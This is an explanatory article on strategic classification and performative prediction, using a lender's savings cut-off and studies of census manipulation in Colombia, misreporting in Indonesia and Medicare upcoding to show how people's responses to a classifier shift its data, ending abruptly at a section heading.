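# Robust Classification When People Adapt to the Classifier

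## What a classifier assumes, and how people's responses break it

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or loan applicants into approved or refused. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by fitting it to past cases whose correct categories are already recorded. This works as long as new cases resemble the past ones. When a classifier determines who gets a loan, a job or a university place, new cases often stop resembling past ones, because people change what they do once they know how they will be judged. Researchers study this problem under two names. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their own data, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. Performative prediction is the broader study of prediction in which using a model changes the data it is later applied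 to.

### A lender and its score

Suppose a lender makes small personal loans. It knows each applicant's income, savings and late payments, which are the applicant's *features*, written x. It wants to predict the *label* y, which is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if they will default. The lender fits a model to its records of old loans, which contain both features and labels. The model is a formula that turns features into a score, and its adjustable numbers are the parameters θ. Applicants who score above a cut-off get a loan.

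A *loss* function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on one case z = (x, y). The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong answer. The *risk* of the model is its average loss over a whole population of cases:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Here D is a probability distribution that describes how common each combination of features and label is. Ordinary supervised learning uses labelled examples to look for the θ with the lowest risk.

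The lender cannot compute the risk directly because it never sees D, only a sample of old loans. To reason from that sample to next year's applicants, it relies on the same-distribution assumption, which says that new cases are drawn independently from the same D as the training data. Suppose the lender sets aside n old loans that it did not use for fitting. Under this assumption, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the error rate on those loans is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true error rate with probability at least 95%. For 10,000 loans, that is about 1.4 percentage points.

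The guarantee holds for any D and any model, however crude. The features do not have to cause repayment. If people with savings repay more often only because people with steady jobs are more likely both to save and to repay, savings still predict repayment as long as the assumption holds.

In an invented example, 500 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have at least $5,000 in savings on the day they apply, and 95% of them repay, compared with 70% of the other 500. The lender knows these rates because it used to lend to everyone. It now decides to approve only applicants with at least $5,000, and it expects 5% of them to default, or 25 bad loans in 500.

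### What happens when applicants learn the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known illustration of this failure, using school admissions. It starts from the finding that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' household, which suggests that an admissions classifier should use that number. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy books nobody will read, without making their child a better student. The school then learns nothing from the number of books these parents own, even though the correlation was real among families who bought books to read.

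The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose 200 of the 500 applicants below the cut-off learn about it and borrow enough from relatives to show a balance of $5,000 for a week. This doesn't change how likely they are to repay, which is still 70%. The lender now approves 700 people, of whom 25 + 60 = 85 default. The default rate is about 12%, more than double the 5% the lender planned for. The 5% estimate was correct for a population in which applicants with a $5,000 balance had saved the money themselves.

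Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the cut-off secret, as credit scorers have long done, is much of a defence. They point out that the rule may leak, that outsiders can often work it out from who gets accepted, and that the law requires disclosure in some applications of public interest.

A recession could also raise the default rate among people with $5,000 in the bank from 5% to 12%, because savers would lose their jobs, even if nobody had heard of the cut-off. Both cases are *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The shift caused by a recession is *environmental drift*, because it would have happened whichever model the lender had chosen. The borrowed balances are a *behavioural shift*, which people cause by responding to the model or to decisions based on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) make the same distinction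 for a hospital in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a system for predicting which patients are urgent may itself change who turns up and when.

The distinction matters because retraining the model on fresh data, the usual remedy for both shifts, has different effects in each case. Retraining on recession data produces a model that suits the recession. If applicants have gamed the data, the retrained model will put less weight on savings and more on something else, such as the number of late payments, which applicants can then game instead. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes how practitioners experience this as a cat-and-mouse game of chasing a moving target. The lender cannot tell from the default rate alone which shift has occurred, and needs separate tests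 to find out.

### The distribution map

To represent a behavioural shift, Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed distribution D with a function D(θ), the *distribution map*, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from making decisions with the model θ.

In the lender's case, θ can be the cut-off alone. With a cut-off of $5,000, the data contain many balances slightly above $5,000. If the lender sets the cut-off at $8,000, balances may cluster just above that amount instead, perhaps in smaller numbers, since not everyone has relatives who can lend that much. The data therefore depend on the cut-off. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, nobody is responding to the classifier, and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

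The quantity that the lender should care about is now

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)),

the *performative risk*: a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. It is easy to see from this what the old guarantee was worth. Loans from before the release let the lender estimate Risk(θ, D(θ₀)), where θ₀ is whatever policy was in force when it collected them. In the example, that gave a default rate of 5%. The release itself produced D(θ), and 12%. Collecting more of the old loans would have made the 5% more precise and no more relevant.

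Two features of the map limit its use. The lender does not know the map in advance, and learns what D(θ) looks like only for models it has tried. In the basic version, Perdomo and colleagues also require a model to produce the same distribution whenever it is released. The map therefore cannot represent the effect of a recession, or a response that builds up slowly as news of the model spreads. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, defend this simplicity because it isolates the effect of deployment from every other reason for data to change. Later researchers have added memory and time to the map where they needed them.

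### Gaming, improvement and outcomes that the prediction changes

The map records that the data moved. It is silent on how, and for the lender a great deal turns on how.

The borrowed balances are an example of *gaming*, in which applicants change their features to get a better decision without changing the outcome being predicted. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but give someone an unintended advantage. Their model covers only gaming, and it counts a decision as correct if it matches what the applicant deserved before changing anything.

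Suppose instead that the same 200 people respond to the cut-off by saving money every month for a year. They then have savings to fall back on if something goes wrong, and 95% of them repay, like the other savers. This is *improvement*, a change of features that also changes the true outcome for the better. The lender approves 700 people and 35 of them default, which is the 5% it had hoped for. It gets 665 good loans instead of the 475 it expected. The balances on the application forms may look the same as under gaming, and the difference shows up only in the repayment records months later. A lender that raises its cut-off because many applicants have balances just above it may therefore be penalizing people who saved as it wanted them to.

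A prediction can also change the outcome without any applicant changing their features, an effect called *outcome performativity*. Suppose the lender stops refusing people with low savings and charges them a higher interest rate instead. Higher payments are harder to meet, so some borrowers default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate, and repayment in the group falls from 70% to, say, 60%. Perdomo and colleagues use this example, in which the forecast of high risk helped cause the defaults, to introduce their subject. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, and sometimes the institution intends this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the prediction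 turns out wrong.

A single loan model can cause several of these responses at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the interest-rate effect easier to handle, since the bank chooses the rate and could predict default separately for each rate it might charge. Customers who rearrange their finances are a harder problem because their response undoes the correlations the model learned.

### An old question about public forecasts

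Economists worried about this long before anyone trained a classifier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting could not work with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, was that a forecast with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in a 1954 paper about prices, and Herbert Simon replied in a separate paper that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody hears, from a public one, which can alter events. They asked whether a public prediction can still come true.

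Let the forecast ŷ and the outcome y both be numbers between 0 and 1, and let y = R(ŷ), where R gives the outcome that follows from publishing each forecast. The graph of R lies in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The diagonal is at 0 on the left edge, so the graph starts on or above it. The diagonal is at 1 on the right edge, so the graph ends on or below it. If R is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

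Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, because supporters relax and stay at home. A forecast of 60% is wrong because it lowers the vote to 57.5%. A forecast of 58% is correct because it lowers the vote by two points, to 58%.

The argument needs R to be continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give a discontinuous example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 whenever it is above, so no single forecast between 0 and 1 comes true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding a correct forecast, even where one exists, requires knowing R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and that forecasters may never manage it. Jordan (1980),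 in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more realistic economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can find accurate public predictions efficiently from data, without assuming continuity, as long as outcomes are bounded and the predictions affect only outcomes, not features. The result allows random forecasts and requires accuracy only on average. In the jumping example, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between "just under a half" and "just over a half" will see an average outcome of one half, which matches the average forecast. However, Perdomo acknowledges that predictions can pass every such test of accuracy and still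 explain none of the variation in outcomes, so an accurate forecast may not be very useful.

Two other warnings from economics concern rules and policies instead of forecasts. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, not flukes in the data, and that these regularities hold only under the institutions in force when the data were collected. The books in the attic and the borrowed balances both fit this well. The law does not cover cases where nobody is manipulating a measure, such as the navigation software Kehrenberg and colleagues mention, which sends so many drivers down the fastest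 road that the road jams.

Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic policy in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A statistical model of the economy summarises decisions people made under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, people decide differently, so the model is no guide to the new policy's effects, however well it fitted the old data. Lucas still thought economists had some chance of predicting how people would respond to a fixed rule that everyone understands, but almost none of predicting the response to a string of unannounced decisions. Applied to lending, this is a further argument against secrecy, because applicants who know the rule at least respond to it rather than to rumours about it.

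### Applicants are not attackers

Machine learning researchers came to this problem through spam. Spammers study a filter and rewrite their messages in response, so future mail depends on the current filter. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a game in which the designer chooses a filter and the sender responds after seeing it. Many earlier models had assumed the worst case, a zero-sum game in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic even for criminals, because a fraudster's goal of making money from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of filtering accurately. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) also allows for interests that are not directly opposed.

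Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves and applied it to people seeking a school place or a job, where the zero-sum assumption fits even worse. In their game, the decision-maker wants to classify as many people correctly as possible, and each applicant wants to be accepted without too much effort or expense. When a good college admits a good student, both benefit. The lender's 500 original savers want the same outcome as the lender. Only the applicants who would probably default can gain from its mistakes, and some of them could become good borrowers.

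Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the distribution map is general enough to include adversarial attacks, so the two subjects differ in the interests of the people involved rather than in the mathematics. A lender that treats every applicant as an attacker will set its cut-off to withstand the largest change anyone could fake, and it will turn away borrowers on whom it would have made money.

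## Telling a behavioural shift from environmental drift

A lender can see within days that more applicants have large balances, but it takes months to find out whether they repay. The usual way to update a model in the meantime is *reweighting*, which needs only the new applicants' features and the old labelled records. The lender counts each old record more or less heavily until the old records have the same mix of features as the new applicants. If p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the shares of people with features x before and after the change, each old record gets the weight w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), and the model's risk on the new population is

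Risk(θ, D_new) = E[w(x) ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D_old.

This equation holds only if people with given features are as likely to repay as they were before. Statisticians call this kind of shift *covariate shift*, in which the mix of features changes but the link between features and label does not. Environmental drift can meet this condition but gaming breaks it, so a lender that reweights without knowing the cause of a shift may make its forecasts worse.

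### What reweighting does to gamed data

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers. 90% of the 400 with high balances repay, as do 50% of the 600 with low balances. Then younger people move into the area, and only 300 of the next 1,000 borrowers have high balances. Borrowers with high balances still have a 90% chance of repaying.

Suppose instead that nobody moves, but a random 300 of the 600 low-balance borrowers hear that balances count and borrow money to inflate theirs. Half of these 300 repay, as they would have anyway. The lender now sees 700 high balances, and 360 + 150 = 510 of those borrowers repay, or about 73%.

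| | Before | After drift | After gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-balance borrowers | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| High-balance borrowers who repay | 360 (90%) | 270 (90%) | 510 (73%) |
| Low-balance borrowers | 600 | 700 | 300 |
| Low-balance borrowers who repay | 300 (50%) | 350 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
| All who repay | 660 | 620 | 660 |
| Reweighted forecast of all who repay | – | 620 | 780 |

After the drift, reweighting multiplies the old high-balance records by 0.75 and the low-balance records by about 1.17, and the forecast is exactly right. After the gaming, the weights are 1.75 and 0.5, and the forecast is 120 repayments too high, a larger error than the lender would have made by keeping its old forecast.

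*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the same point about methods that assume covariate shift. It reports a test of a gaming-resistant model on smartphone users in Kenya.

Once the repayment records arrive, the lender can check the 90%. Among 700 borrowers, a fall to 73% is far too large to be chance. But the fall doesn't identify the cause, because the link can change with or without a response to the model. Fybish and Susnjak note that a deployed model can cause either covariate shift or *concept shift*, which is a change in the link. Reweighting still works if the lender's cut-off only attracts more genuine savers, which is a behavioural shift, but it fails if a recession puts savers out of work, which is an environmental one.

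The total number of people who repay also helps distinguish gaming from a recession, because pure gaming leaves it at 660 and a recession lowers it. But a lender that now refuses everyone with a low balance never learns how many of them would have repaid, so it cannot work out the total.

Monitoring software rarely settles the question either. Most of it looks for *concept drift*, which researchers define broadly. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) counts changes in the features, the labels or the relationship between them as concept drift. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) warns that staff may not even be able to tell from a drift alarm whether the cause is a seasonal change or a parsing error in their own software.

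It makes sense to rule out the software error first. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), Leest and colleagues do this by drawing a causal diagram of the whole system and dividing responsibility for a shift among its parts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues for separating changes in the population from changes in how a system produces its data. Neither separation is enough for the lender to distinguish applicants who inflate their balances from applicants who lose their jobs, because both changes happen outside its software.

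### Timing and bunching in Colombia

To show that people responded to a model, an investigator needs an estimate of what the data would have looked like without it. The easiest comparison is with the period before the model's release. If balances start to climb in the week after a lender publishes its cut-off, gaming is a likely explanation, but if they started climbing months earlier, publication can't be the cause unless the rule had leaked. Timing is weak evidence on its own, because other events that week could also have raised balances, and a response that spreads slowly by word of mouth may have no clear starting date.

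Another sign of a behavioural shift is *bunching*, an excess of people just on the favourable side of a cut-off and a shortage just on the other side. A recession changes many people's balances, but there is no reason to expect it to cluster them at a $5,000 cut-off.

Both signs appeared in Colombia's first census of the poor, which ran from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997. Until then, the number of people at each score showed no consistent jump at 47.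 From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

A jump at a cut-off can appear without any cheating if the formula produces some scores more often than others. Camacho and Conover checked this by counting the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and found no jump at 47. The timing was harder to interpret because Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in the 1999 recession. They therefore calculated scores from national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat, and found that the distribution was smooth at 47 in all three years. They also checked whether officials had started visiting poorer neighbourhoods, and found that the mix of neighbourhoods had stayed roughly constant.

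Officials, rather than families, seem to have done much of the cheating. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose families had almost the same answers as others in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same supervisor and a score of 31. The motive may have been political, since the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election.

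A search for bunching just below the cut-off of 47 would have missed the 45,000, because their scores were 16 points below it. Recalculating their scores from the recorded answers would also have missed them if someone had made up the answers. Bunching also needs a sharp cut-off. If a lender lowers its interest rate gradually as balances rise, gamers have no single point to gather at. Bunching can also occur without gaming, as when people save honestly until they reach $5,000.

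Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, or a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It depends on the household surveys giving a good indication of what an honest census would have found.

### A randomised experiment in Indonesia

Comparison with an unincentivised group works only if its members believe that their answers don't matter. An experiment in Indonesia suggests that they may not believe this. The government there uses a census of household possessions to decide who gets benefits, and keeps the formula secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues arranged for the 2015 census of 25 million households to ask different questions in different provinces. They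 randomly assigned each of the 34 provinces a question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms and, in a separate draw, a question about either mobile-phone SIM cards or toilets.

Randomising deals with the main weakness of the earlier tests, because a recession or a fall in television prices should affect both groups of provinces about equally. A lender could do the same by publishing its cut-off in randomly chosen regions first. If it cannot randomise, it can stagger the release and check whether the shift follows the release from region to region. This evidence is weaker if the lender starts with the regions where it already expects trouble. Both designs can understate the response if news of the rule spreads between regions, and they miss any response that takes longer than the trial.

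About six months after the census, Banerjee and colleagues looked at a separate national survey of some 290,000 households, which the government does not use to allocate benefits. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting one was 1.7 percentage points lower. About 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15%. The questions about rooms, SIM cards and toilets had no detectable effect. A year later, the difference in reported television ownership had disappeared.

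People might have stopped buying televisions, or they might have stopped admitting to owning them. To find out, Banerjee and colleagues checked monthly sales figures from shops, which did not depend on what households said. For ownership to fall by 15% in six months, sales would have had to fall by 61%. Sales did not fall detectably, and the preferred estimate rules out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the change was therefore in reporting.

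An audit against a second measure is the most direct way to tell false reports from real changes, but it can fail if people can manipulate that measure too. It also may not identify who reported falsely. The sales figures were totals for groups of provinces, so they could not show which households had hidden a television.

None of this shows that benefits went to the wrong people, and the amount of mistargeting remains unmeasured. The new questions never entered the formula, so lying about a television did not affect anyone's eligibility, and the experiment measured misreporting in a later survey rather than in the census. Banerjee and colleagues also simulated a formula that included televisions, under which denying ownership would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by up to 12 percentage points.

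Comparing the two countries does not show that secrecy reduces cheating. Colombian officials had the formula and Indonesian households did not, but officials who controlled the records did most of the cheating in Colombia, and the Indonesian study never tested what would happen if the government published its formula.

### Medicare, where two causes look alike

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person they enrol. The amount depends on a risk score that predicts the person's medical costs, mostly from diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2014) point out in *Upcoding or Selection?* that the insurers themselves report these diagnoses.

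Medicare can overpay private plans for two reasons. Insurers may record more diagnoses for the same patient, which is called *coding intensity*, or *upcoding* when the aim is to raise the payment. People who cost less than their scores predict may also be more likely to join private plans, which is called *favourable selection*. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* notes that selection can lead to overpayment without the insurer doing anything. In both cases, people in private plans cost less than other people with the same score, so comparing costs at each score, as the lender compared repayment at each balance, cannot separate the two.

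Geruso and Layton avoided this problem by looking at the whole market. Selection only moves people between private plans and the government's own plan, so it cannot change the average health of everyone in both. If the average score across both rises as private plans grow, something else must have changed. The published version, *Upcoding* (2020), found that average scores did rise as private plans grew, and that declining health did not explain the rise. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015) reports their estimate that private plans inflated scores by 6% to 16%, with the most inflation at insurers most closely integrated with doctors. The check on health matters because the method would mislead if older people happened to become sicker in the places where private plans were growing. The method also measures all extra recording of diagnoses, whether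 or not the diagnoses are false.

The size of the problem is still disputed. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will pay 14% more ($76 billion) for people in private plans in 2026 than it would have paid to cover them itself. In its press release, MedPAC (2026) attributes this mainly to selection and coding, and estimates that selection alone adds about 11%. The report acknowledges that the available data often make it impossible to separate all the causes. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that campaigns for private plans, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%.

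According to Healthcare Dive, payments to private Medicare plans fell relative to the rest of Medicare after the government recently introduced a new risk model intended to reduce the effect of coding. A fall would be expected if insurers had been upcoding, but also if they had kept reporting exactly the same diagnoses under a less generous formula. To tell whether their behaviour changed, one would have to apply the same formula to the diagnoses from before and after the new model.

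### Ranking suspected gamers

Audits are expensive, so a regulator that suspects upcoding has to decide which insurers to audit first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, developed a method for this. They assume that insurer p chooses the rate d at which it reports a diagnosis so as to maximise

R(d) − λ_p c(d − d*_p).

R is the payment, d*_p is the true rate among the insurer's patients, and c is the cost of exaggerating. λ_p measures how strongly the insurer is deterred from gaming, so the insurers that game the most have the lowest λ_p.

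The regulator sees d but not d*, and a high reported rate may only mean that the patients are sick. Chang and colleagues give an example with R(d) = d and a cost equal to the square of the exaggeration. One insurer, with λ = 10 and a true rate of 5%, reports 10%. Another, with λ = 30 and a true rate of 12%, reports about 14%. A regulator that audits the highest reported rate first would start with the second insurer, although the first reported double its true rate.

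Chang and colleagues proved that λ cannot be calculated from such data, but that a regulator can still rank insurers correctly by λ. The method uses patients' recorded characteristics to estimate how often each insurer would have reported the diagnosis for the same patients. Insurers that would have reported it more often have a lower λ. This relies on the strong assumptions that the records contain everything that affects both a patient's diagnosis and their choice of insurer, that every insurer has some chance of enrolling every type of patient, and that all remaining differences between insurers are due to gaming. If an insurer's doctors are better at finding real disease, the method would wrongly attribute its extra diagnoses to gaming.

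In simulations with 20 agents whose populations differed considerably, seven audits chosen by the best causal method found on average 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for seven chosen by a standard method for finding unusual records. The causal method's advantage disappeared when the agents had similar populations. When the populations differed most, auditing the agents with the highest payouts was worse than choosing at random.

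The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues used the Medicare claims of 37,893 people to rank American states by how readily their healthcare providers seemed to diagnose diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health system. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that were for-profit. Of the top five positive correlations, only this one was significant at the usual 5% level, and with 104 comparisons, about five would reach that level by chance. The claims also came from the part of Medicare where, according to Geruso and Layton, diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers, so there may have been little gaming to find.

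Even a perfect ranking would not show that a shift had occurred. If every insurer games to the same degree, the method finds no difference between them.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents CheckerBoard, a method for detecting whether a model's predictions are changing the data. It replaces the predictions with an arbitrary pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals. A lender using it might approve everyone with a high balance and refuse everyone else for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approvals attract more applicants of the same kind, high balances should become more common in the first period and less common in the second. The effect of a recession would not reverse each time the lender reversed its rule. CheckerBoard compares the applications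 at the start and end of each period and uses a statistical test to check whether the changes follow the predictions.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two ordinary drift detectors on drift caused by a model. ADWIN, which they applied to the features, detected all but the weakest cases, but it cannot tell such drift from any other kind. DDM, which monitors the error rate, detected none, because the simulated drift did not raise the model's error rate and sometimes lowered it.

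CheckerBoard detected nearly all drift except the weakest in two real datasets, on water quality and loans, to which the researchers had added artificial responses. It failed on a credit-card dataset in which 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. When the model caused no drift, CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but they set the significance level at 1%, so a well-calibrated test would raise a false alarm in about 1% of runs. Slow environmental drift can also cause false alarms if it moves a cluster of people from one side of the pattern to the other within a single period.

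A lender would need to run CheckerBoard soon after releasing a model, because once people have finished adapting to it, there is no drift left to detect. The lender would also have to refuse some applicants it expects to repay and approve some it expects to default. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that another method is needed where such deliberate mistakes are unethical or impractical. They also had no real dataset with known model-caused drift on which to test CheckerBoard.

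## Modelling how people respond

By the time a lender detects gaming in its data, it has already made the bad loans. To compare cut-offs before releasing any, it needs a model of how applicants would respond to each one. Building that model requires assumptions about what applicants want, how much money or effort they need to change their features, how much they know about the rule, and whether they act alone or together. Most research on strategic classification assumes that applicants want only a favourable decision, know the rule exactly, and act alone.

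### Best response

Under these assumptions, each person chooses a *best response*, which is the feature change that gives them the most benefit after its cost:

x(θ) = argmax over x′ of f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here x is the person's original features, and x′ is any set of features they could change to. The function f(x′) is 1 if the model θ accepts someone with features x′, and 0 if it refuses them. The *cost function* c(x, x′) gives the cost of moving from x to x′, in units where acceptance is worth 1. "Argmax" means the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) largest. Working out x(θ) for everyone in the population gives the distribution map D(θ).

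Suppose a loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and every $1,000 borrowed from relatives to inflate a balance costs the applicant $80 in interest and favours. With a cut-off of $5,000, an applicant with $3,000 pays $160 to show $5,000 and gains $40 overall. An applicant with $2,000 would have to pay $240, so they do nothing. Everyone with between $2,500 and $5,000 moves to exactly $5,000, because a higher balance would cost more and bring no further benefit.

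The formula is simple, but Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) consider choosing its cost function a central challenge. They point out in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that the cost function completely determines which changes are rational.

### Linear, quadratic and graph-based costs

The $80 per $1,000 is a *linear* cost, because each extra dollar costs as much as the last. For several features, a linear cost is Σ c_i |x′_i − x_i|, where c_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, work out the best response to a rule that accepts anyone whose weighted score Σ θ_i x_i reaches a threshold. Under a linear cost, people change only the feature with the lowest c_i/θ_i, which is the cost of raising the score by one point.

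Under a *quadratic* cost, Σ c_i (x′_i − x_i)², each further unit costs more than the last, so people spread their effort. Someone who is G points short of the threshold changes feature i by

G × (θ_i / c_i) / Σ_j (θ_j² / c_j).

Suppose a lender's score weights savings at 0.75 and income at 0.25, and both are equally hard to change. An applicant is 7.5 points short. Under a linear cost, they raise savings by 10 and leave income alone. Under a quadratic cost, they raise savings by 9 and income by 3. A lender that wrongly assumes linear costs will therefore look for gaming in savings and trust the income figures.

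A quadratic cost can also include terms for pairs of features. Miller and colleagues use a cost of this kind, where changing two features together can have a lower cost than changing one alone, as when a second job raises both income and savings.

Some features can't change by small amounts. For these, a modeller can draw a *graph*, with a point for each possible combination of feature values and an arrow for each change that someone could make. In the simplest version, a person can follow one arrow at no cost and cannot make any other change. In other versions, each arrow has a cost, and a longer move has the cost of the route with the lowest total. Arrows can run one way. For example, a customer can close a ten-year-old bank account but can't reopen it with its history. The drawback is size, since 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million points.

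Whichever form the modeller chooses, the prices have to come from somewhere, and estimating them takes experiments of its own.

### Evidence against perfect best response

Economists call a theory a *microfoundation* if it derives a population's behaviour from individuals' choices. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that perfect best response is a poor microfoundation for yes-or-no decisions.

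In the lending example, best response leaves nobody with a balance between $2,500 and $5,000 and produces a spike at exactly $5,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that whenever people best respond and any of them move, the new distribution must have a jump, with an empty region below the boundary. Real data often look different. In 2003, American lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850, yet the distribution of scores appears smooth, with people at every level. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump at the rounding points.

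The distribution of scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers grading the papers raised scores that fell just short. The jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012, although pupils still had strong reason to aim for the pass mark. Like the Colombian officials who altered poverty scores, the teachers knew the exact rule and could change the recorded scores. The best-response model may describe such insiders much better than it describes ordinary applicants.

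The credit scores and restaurant ratings are weaker evidence than the exams, since a smooth distribution could also mean that few people were gaming. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may use different cut-offs and consider other features. The Kenyan smartphone experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight provides more direct evidence. Its app rewarded participants if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who could see the rule's exact weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who could not see them often failed to do so.

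Two common refinements do not help much. Letting costs differ between people changes who moves but not where they move. Miller and colleagues allow approximate best responses, which need only achieve a fixed share of the largest possible net benefit. People can then overshoot the boundary but still never stop short of it.

### Vanishing stability and needlessly harsh rules

Assuming perfect best response also gives misleading results about retraining. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. When the model is a cut-off on a single feature, a stable model exists if everyone best responds, but Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that none exists if a randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, never respond.

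To see why, suppose that applicants who really have more than $5,000 will probably repay, that those with less probably won't, and that the lender minds both kinds of mistake equally. With a cut-off of $5,000, most of the people who inflate their balances to $5,000 will default, so retraining raises the cut-off. As it rises, the people who can still reach it are richer, and eventually they are worth accepting. By then, the only people left between $5,000 and the cut-off are those who never respond. Their balances are honest and most of them will repay, so retraining lowers the cut-off to $5,000 and the cycle starts again. If everyone responded, this gap would be empty and the lender would have no reason to lower the cut-off. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the cut-off swung widely even when only about 1% did not respond.

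A lender that planned ahead and believed that everyone best responds would choose a cut-off of $7,500. Everyone who really has at least $5,000 can afford to reach it and nobody else can, so gaming no longer causes any mistakes. But the lender would refuse an applicant who really has $6,000 but hasn't heard about the rule or has no relatives to borrow from. If there are many such applicants, a lower cut-off would be more accurate.

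Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, for a single feature and under mild assumptions, that perfect best response leads to the highest optimal cut-off of any model in a broad class. The class contains every model in which nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth, and nobody loses their place because the cut-off falls. Perfect best response therefore also leads to the highest *social burden*, the average amount that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They take the moral position that a decision-maker with several plausible models of behaviour should not pick the one that does the most harm.

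### Noisy response

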